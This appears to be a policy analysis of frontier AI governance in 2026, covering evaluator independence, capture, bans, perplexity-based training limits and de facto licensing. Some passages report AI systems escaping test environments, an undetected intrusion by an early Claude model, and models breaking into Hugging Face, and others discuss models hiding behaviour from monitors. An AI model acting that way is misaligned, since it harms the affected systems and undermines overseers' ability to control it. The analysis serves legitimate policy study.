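Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. The point about size is reasonable, since the whole assessment took about half a year of one person's work. Money may not be the main obstacle, as METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The criticism of METR's independence looks weaker after its November review, in which it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. The criticism of its authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but it can ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

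### Who sets the standard and who applies it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified benchmark that the NSA helps build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the same agency sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its errors.

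If the benchmark contains a badly designed task that models can pass by a trick, the NSA would see a high score and designate a harmless model, with no reason to suspect the test. An assessor that had not written the benchmark would be more likely to notice the flaw. Separating benchmark design from assessment also makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing a result, whether to spare a favoured company or to catch an unpopular one.

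The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government under special contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and staff who understand cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. The extra step would add time and cost to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

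This would make the assessors more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors all the centres the Federation names. The NSA itself sponsors one of them, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor may hesitate to tell its sponsor that a benchmark is flawed. A centre sponsored by another department, such as one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, would be a safer choice.

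The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It protects American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones to gather intelligence. If a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, the NSA may prefer to exploit it rather than have it repaired. The agency is therefore well qualified to measure how dangerous a model is, but less suited to deciding alone what should happen to the flaws the model finds.

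### Secrecy and trusted partners

The case for a secret benchmark is strong, because secrecy makes the test harder to game and keeps a detailed list of dangerous abilities away from attackers. Some tests may also draw on intelligence about real weaknesses in government systems. Sharing such material with more assessors creates risks. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

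De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and keep some technical details classified. But export rules for encryption show that it can publish a threshold while keeping its methods secret. For decades, the rules stated the key length that brought a product under control, so companies could tell whether their products were covered. De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, and yearly figures on how many models it examined and what it decided. If a review passed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. That default would stop reviews from dragging on, but it would also put pressure on testers who had found something worrying and needed another week.

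The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the choice of trusted partners. De Mooy reported in August that about 100 organisations had access, with no published criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its rivals can, so the choice matters commercially as well as for security. Unwritten rules are likely to favour companies with good contacts in Washington.

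The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Such criteria might include whether an applicant runs a power grid or maintains software that thousands of others use, and whether it can keep the model secure. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the model's abilities. The government could still withhold the names of some partners, since attackers might target organisations that have access. A rejected applicant should at least learn which criterion it failed and be able to appeal.

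### Capture

Regulatory capture can affect any organisation that oversees an industry, even without bribery. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. The supervisors had legal powers and permanent access, the two things AI evaluators most want.

Funding is the most obvious way for developers to influence evaluators. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. It relies mainly on donations, which not every evaluator could do. A government could instead charge developers a levy and use it to pay evaluators, so that no company chose or paid its own evaluator.

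Future jobs and deals can have the same effect. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which reduce this problem for individuals but are less useful when the company might buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as independent oversight.

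Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In a small field, a rule against such ties might exclude most of the experts. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would having a second team with different backgrounds review their conclusions.

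The shortage of experts also means that apparently separate checks may rely on the same people. METR evaluates models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and advises the EU AI Office on how to assess loss of control. None of this is improper, but if METR's methods missed a danger, two companies and two public authorities might all miss it. Governments could reduce that risk by funding at least one team that develops its own methods from scratch.

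Evaluators depend on companies for access, and voluntary agreements cannot remove that form of dependence. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can offer worse terms next time or choose someone else. A legal right of entry, like the one the EU AI Office has for its appointed experts, would take away that option. Anthropic says that by 15 December 2026 it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Evaluators should be able to publish their own views on that proposal, since a company has an interest in how its inspectors work.

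## How these designs differ from outright prohibition

Monitoring, adaptive rules and staged access leave an activity lawful and change the conditions on it as evidence comes in. Under a prohibition, a developer has no routine way to get permission, however good its safeguards are. Inspection powers don't distinguish the two approaches, because an inspector with a legal right of entry could enforce a ban as easily as a safety rule.

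### What a ban can forbid, and for how long

People who call for a ban on AI may have very different activities in mind.

| What the rule forbids | Example | What an inspector would examine | What could escape the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Making sexual images of people without their consent | Products and what they produce | Private use of downloaded models |
| A capability | Carrying out AI research without human direction | Test results for finished models | Models that hide the ability |
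| A scale of training | Any training run above 10^26 operations | Chips, electricity use and training records | Equally capable models trained more efficiently |
| All frontier development | Building anything more capable than today's best model | All of these, and research as well | Small secret projects |

Bans also differ in how they end. A permanent ban has no planned end, while a moratorium ends on a set date unless someone renews it. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. A conditional ban ends once there is evidence that specified conditions have been met. The same institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can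 build it safely and strong public support for building it.

A moratorium can expire before anyone has learned anything, while a conditional ban can last forever if nobody can meet the condition.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It has also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers both using such a system and putting it on the market, according to the legal text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The equivalent percentage for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3%.

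The ban has no end date, but Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers can still offer an image generator with adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as software that detects abuse. They do not have to apply to anyone first.

Even this ban needs guidance that officials can update, because what counts as adequate will change as users find ways round the safeguards. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The AI Act also requires the Commission to assess every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing. Legislators added nudification to that list later, through the Digital Omnibus.

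A prohibition can therefore be part of an adaptive system, and it needs monitoring like any other rule. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcing it will require someone to find the sites' owners and notice when a blocked site returns under another name.

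### Why a use is easier to ban than an ability

Legislators can describe a nudification app in a sentence, and a regulator can recognise one by its output. The harm is already familiar, and hardly any legitimate work depends on making nude images of people without their consent.

General abilities are harder to ban than specific uses because the same skill often has good and bad uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break into a hospital or help the hospital's supplier fix the flaw first. Removing the skill might also make the model worse at writing secure software. Everyone with access to the model has access to the ability, even when the law allows only some of them to use it for a given purpose.

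A law against creating AI with dangerous abilities would forbid an outcome that developers cannot reliably predict before training. Legislators can instead limit the scale of training, which developers can calculate in advance, but DeepSeek's V3 showed that scale is only loosely related to ability.

### The case for stopping

People who want to prohibit superintelligence doubt that preparation could work against such a danger. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that governments have usually acted after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and Congress reformed financial regulation after the recession that began in 2007. A country can survive a plane crash or a recession and then write better rules, but Mark and Scher argue that it may be unable to recover from a misaligned AI that surpasses general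 human intelligence, so "a reactive response may be too late".

They use this argument to support government approval of models and secrecy for some research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument further. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can test their control methods only on AI too weak to defeat them. The first real test would come with a system strong enough to do so, and nobody would get a second attempt. They therefore want an international halt.

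One objection is that the world has had warnings and companies have acted on them. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody noticed the January intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 for about seven months. Future warnings may also be harder to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The 2026 escapes are good evidence that people can catch some dangerous behaviour in current models, but little evidence that they could catch it in a model much better at hiding it.

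Some campaigners also argue that partial measures, such as a reporting law or a two-week wait, make the race look supervised and give politicians an excuse to stop there. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, conclude that the value of a first real standard probably outweighs this danger, because people could add stricter limits later. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty against frontier development and think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but they argue that its supporters should back capacity-building in the meantime. The campaigners' worry about complacency is reasonable, but a ban would need many of the same inspectors and tests, so opposing them could make a ban harder to enforce.

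### What a ban would cost

The main drawback of a ban is that it would delay or prevent benefits. OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* gave the prospect of a much better world as one of two fundamental reasons for building the technology. If a ten-year ban on superintelligence delayed the cure for a disease by ten years, people would die of that disease in the meantime who would have lived without the ban.

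Supporters of a ban reply that a delay postpones most of the benefits, while extinction destroys all of them. Many would also allow narrower AI, such as systems that design medicines, so a ban would not stop all progress. This reply is strong if the chance of catastrophe is substantial and the ban gives researchers time to reduce it. It is weaker if the ban lasts for generations or if safety research depends on studying the systems the ban forbids.

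OpenAI now accepts part of the argument. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Catching cheats

Rival states would join a ban only if they could tell whether the others were keeping to it. Large training runs are fairly easy to find because of the chips and electricity they use. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that each chip performed about 10^18 operations an hour. A 100-day run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 40,000 chips, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period would need only about 400, which a company could hide in part of an ordinary data centre.

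The limit would also have to keep falling. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months, a developer could match today's models with a tenth of the computing power in about four and a half years. Verification would therefore become harder while more people could afford the computing power needed to break the limit.

Governments could try to slow that trend by restricting research as well as training. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940, American scientists withheld a finding that graphite would work well in nuclear reactors. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy helped, but so did the German error. Compulsory secrecy would also face legal trouble in the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that classifying AI research violates freedom of speech unless the government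 can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Even good inspections would not make a rival want to join a ban. Winter and Bullock object that authoritarian states would carry on regardless. Supporters of a ban answer that this is a reason for an international agreement, and that a dictator who expected to lose control of superintelligence would have no reason to build it. But a government that sees superintelligence as a weapon it can control has a strong motive to cheat, especially if everyone else has stopped.

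### OpenAI's evolving limits

In November, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and relax them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The limits need a measure that laboratories can share. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the suggestion is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the text contains *N* tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, and the model gave each token that actually came next a probability *p*. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is

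*L* = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of ln *p* over all *N* tokens)

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Better predictions give lower scores.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that *L* was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. This means the typical probability the models give to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Over this seemingly small change, the models went from fluent conversation to expert cybersecurity and new mathematical results.

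OpenAI measured pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the older rate and about eight months at the new one.

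Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Constantin notes that OpenAI's plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. Without those details, the plan is a proposal for negotiation that nobody could yet enforce.

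### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The measure covers pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on an index of overall capability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

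A developer could also change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately but might miss subtler ones.

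Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining could make AI progress more dangerous, because it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress of those years. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held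 for the leading companies, a year's normal progress would take about two years under a limit. Ivanov is unsure that it would, because companies might put far more effort into other methods once they could no longer improve pretraining.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one company's software divides it into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike a crude limit of this kind, but the example it gives, of GPT-4.5 and o3, does not depend on comparing companies. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove much of this problem.

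Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These are better measures for a limit, though each is harder to define than loss. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry mainly that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so progress could jump if the limit ended suddenly or one company broke it. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too, which brings back the difficulty of inspecting ideas.

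### Microsoft's legal limits

OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between companies, but Microsoft wants limits in law. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for an evidence-based debate on whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Microsoft is particularly concerned about AI that builds more capable successors through several rounds without meaningful human oversight. Governments would set "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards and limits as systems became more capable and independent. People could still use AI to help with research they directed.

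Legislators would also give governments powers in advance to deal with other dangers. Officials could first demand information or more testing, then set conditions on how companies use a model, and finally restrict access to computing power or permit stronger public control. This is adaptive governance with prohibition as one possible result. The limit on AI research also avoids the main weakness of a general ban on an ability, because it applies to what companies let a system do. An inspector could check whether a person had approved each new training run, even if nobody could say exactly how capable the system was.

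However, approval can become a formality. A researcher who approves 200 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day has about two and a half minutes for each. The law would have to define how much a person must understand before oversight counts as meaningful.

### When a halt is a ban

A rule might require developers to stop training above a certain limit until adequate safeguards exist. This rule is a prohibition while it lasts, because no developer can get permission to continue. Whether it is also an adaptive rule depends on how it can end.

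The condition for lifting a restriction must be one that people could meet and recognise as met. "A monitoring method that catches 99% of planted sabotage in an agreed test" would qualify. "Proof that the model is safe" probably would not, because nobody knows how to prove that about a general-purpose model, and a rule that required it would in practice be a permanent ban.

Someone must also have a duty to judge the evidence by a deadline. If a regulator can ignore a successful test, the halt may continue for political reasons. Developers should not be the judges, because they would profit from ending the halt. The rule must also leave researchers free to produce the evidence, for example by letting them test safeguards on models below the limit. If the safeguards can be tested only on models above the limit, the rule prevents researchers from producing the evidence needed to lift it.

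The likely length of the halt also matters. If researchers have a 50% chance of meeting the condition each year, the halt would last two years on average, with a 0.1% chance of lasting more than ten. If the annual chance is 5%, it would last 20 years on average, with a 60% chance of lasting more than ten. The wording of the law could be identical in both cases, so legislators need an estimate of how hard the research is to judge how long a halt they are voting for.

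On these tests, Pachocki's proposal could become an adaptive rule, because a successor to current monitoring software is a recognisable research goal. It still needs a standard of success and someone to judge whether it has been met. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is closer to a ban, since it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or the public approves. Supporters may see that as a strength because, if the danger is extinction, they would rather have a halt that is too hard to end than one that a company or an impatient government could end too soon.

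## How these designs differ from a single licensing regime

A halt that ends when a developer meets a stated condition is already close to a licensing regime, because the developer has to satisfy somebody before it can go ahead. People also use the word "licence" loosely, for almost any official involvement in a release. Three questions help to tell a real licence from a scheme that only resembles one:

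1. Is the activity unlawful until an authority approves it?
2. Who has to prove what?
3. Can one authority refuse?

In a full licensing regime, the activity is unlawful by default, the applicant has to prove that it meets a standard, and a single authority can refuse the application. Under monitoring, by contrast, a company that must report an incident within 72 hours can keep selling its model while officials read the report. Much of the legislation on frontier AI also does not impose licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international approaches by the US think tank CSIS, found four recurring measures. They include a written safety framework, public disclosure of that framework and an assessment of the model's risks, none of which requires a developer to get permission.

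### How drug and nuclear licences work

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it plans to try the drug on people. Trials may start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. They typically begin with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then applies to sell the drug for a stated use, and has to show that the drug works for that use and that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA aims to decide most standard applications in about ten months.

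The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a particular plant at a particular site. Its safety review covers whether the plant will protect the public and has little to do with how customers use the electricity. Inspectors work at the plant permanently, and the operator needs approval for significant changes.

Much of this could carry over to AI. An authority could require developers to pay for the evidence, try a model on small groups before large ones, and accept inspections after approval. But approval for a stated use makes little sense for a general-purpose model. Examining 500 uses at one a week would take almost ten years. Drug law has a small version of the same problem, since doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed, but with a general-purpose model almost every use would be unreviewed.

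A licence for AI would therefore probably resemble the nuclear safety review. The authority would check for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and leave ordinary uses to other regulators. AI would be harder to review than a reactor, however. Engineers have decades of experience analysing how reactors fail, and a plant changes slowly, whereas several of AI's dangers have no agreed test and a developer may update its model every few weeks.

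### The case for a single authority

A licence puts the burden of proof on developers, who have the evidence. A developer with no test results gets no approval, so it gains nothing by skipping the tests.

The review also comes before the harm, which matters most when nobody can undo a release, as with published weights.

A single authority would also make clear who is responsible. In June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's models, the Commerce Secretary signed the letter, the Treasury Secretary was the contact for a company that had raised concerns, and the National Cyber Director held technical meetings. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that the Cyber Director thought the Treasury had become too involved, while the Treasury Secretary and his allies thought the Cyber Director lacked urgency. Dividing responsibility this way makes it hard for companies to know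 whose objection counts and for voters to know whom to blame if something goes wrong.

### The case against

Reviews take time, and on METR's latest estimate, time horizons would grow almost sevenfold during a review as long as the FDA's. Officials also have a reason to be slow, because they may face an inquiry if they approve a dangerous model, while hardly anyone notices benefits that arrive late. Competitors abroad would not have to wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that US limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell rival models.

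Licences tend to favour companies that are already large. If an application costs $10 million in tests and legal fees, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 50% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Even a voluntary scheme can have this effect. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that close cooperation with the White House lets leading developers "borrow the legitimacy of the state" while keeping out potential competitors.

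A single authority is also a single point of failure. If its test misses a danger, no other body has the job of catching it. A politician who wants to favour one company also needs to influence only one office. The authority's design can reduce these risks. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress moved regulation to a new commission partly because the two jobs conflicted.

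The most serious weakness of licensing for AI may be internal deployment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office as well as the public. A licence to release models would not have applied, because the test did not involve a release. A licence to train them would apply earlier, but the authority would have to decide before there was a finished model to test.

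### Two companies, one summer

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 two companies withdrew or held back their best models until officials were satisfied.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, made the government's preview of new models voluntary and disclaimed mandatory licensing. According to press reports cited by Just Security, officials had planned a 90-day preview but cut it to 30 days to reassure the industry.

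On 10 June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Amodei's call, could not stop a release.

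At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, two days after Amodei's call, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone.

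Anthropic's account makes the letter look like an overreaction. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. According to the company, the reported way round those safeguards had uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Commerce did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

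The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, would not confirm this at a congressional hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had made its own assessment. He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

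On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. The next day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had told the government who was taking part. It also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

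Commerce eased its restrictions on Anthropic that same day. Mayer Brown reports that a second letter let certain partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but did not mention an exemption for Fable. On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

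General release of GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July, 13 days after its preview began. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" after tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light, and Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials.

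The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to the text and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

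### Whether the approval was really optional

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, gives the fullest version of the argument that approval had become compulsory in practice. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The order created a voluntary route, the letter to Anthropic showed what the government could do to a company, and OpenAI then did as officials asked. Conner accepts that the restriction on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed it too, but objects mainly to one president deciding in secret. Without published rules, Conner warns, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

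The criticism also comes from the other side of politics. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. This complaint is more practical, because a developer can plan around a strict standard but not around one that officials have yet to work out.

The administration replies that companies decide when and how to release their models, and that meetings and tests with government experts are voluntary. The order's text supports this. OpenAI also gave some safety reasons of its own for a phased release, saying tests could not capture every way people might use or combine the new models. But Altman had called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned to launch openly.

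Kessler's testimony is harder to reconcile with a voluntary system. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's route. A company that heard this would have good reason to treat the route as compulsory.

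### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce's tools may be weaker than they look. Export controls stop companies from sending certain goods or know-how abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting a foreigner use Fable counts as such a release, because the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or source code.

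It is hard to see why distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the replies, should bring those replies under the rules on deemed exports. Commerce could argue that the replies give the technology away. But the rules already exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code, slowly and imperfectly.

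Mayer Brown raises several more difficulties. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked this power. Part of the letter's legal basis concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to stop exports of chip technology to China, as Just Security explains, but it had never used one this way.

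One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the restriction. Commerce lifted it a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the power will remain legally doubtful but still useful as a threat, since few companies would want to test it in court by launching a model.

The three questions separate what the order says from what happened to each company.

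| | Unlawful until approved? | Who had to prove what? | Could one authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug | Yes | The company, that benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Yes, the FDA |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | Yes, for foreign persons, with exemptions from 26 June | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce, with no published standard | Yes, Commerce |
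| GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | No | In practice OpenAI had to satisfy officials, with no published standard | Not openly, but Commerce could have sent a similar letter |

Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement, but Commerce created it by letter for that company alone. GPT-5.6 is the better example of a de facto licence, because no law required approval but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models. The evidence is strong for those few weeks but weaker as a guide to later releases, which may depend on a framework that the public has not seen.

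In both cases the companies faced the main burden of a licence without the protections that usually come with one, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. That would write into law much of the control the administration already exercises, but companies could challenge it.

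The uncertainty also affected the government's own programme to promote American AI abroad, because foreign buyers had just seen the government cut off their access to two leading models overnight.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's outline for a federal law, published on 30 November, would put some of this into statute. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

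A plan that makes developers wait for government review is a licensing regime if they need a positive decision before going ahead. If they may go ahead once the wait is over, the government has a veto instead, and officials have to act in time to use it. US law uses the veto model elsewhere. A drug company can start the first human trial of a drug 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, and large companies that plan to merge can usually do so after a waiting period unless the government objects. A veto prevents officials from delaying a model by failing to act, but an understaffed agency may let a dangerous one through.

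David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". In October he had objected more specifically to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is plausible, because a training run of that size would cost less than $20 million at the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 and the chip price DeepSeek assumed for it, and many start-ups can raise that much. Legislators could exempt companies with low revenue, as California does for its strictest duties, but they might then miss a small company's dangerous model.

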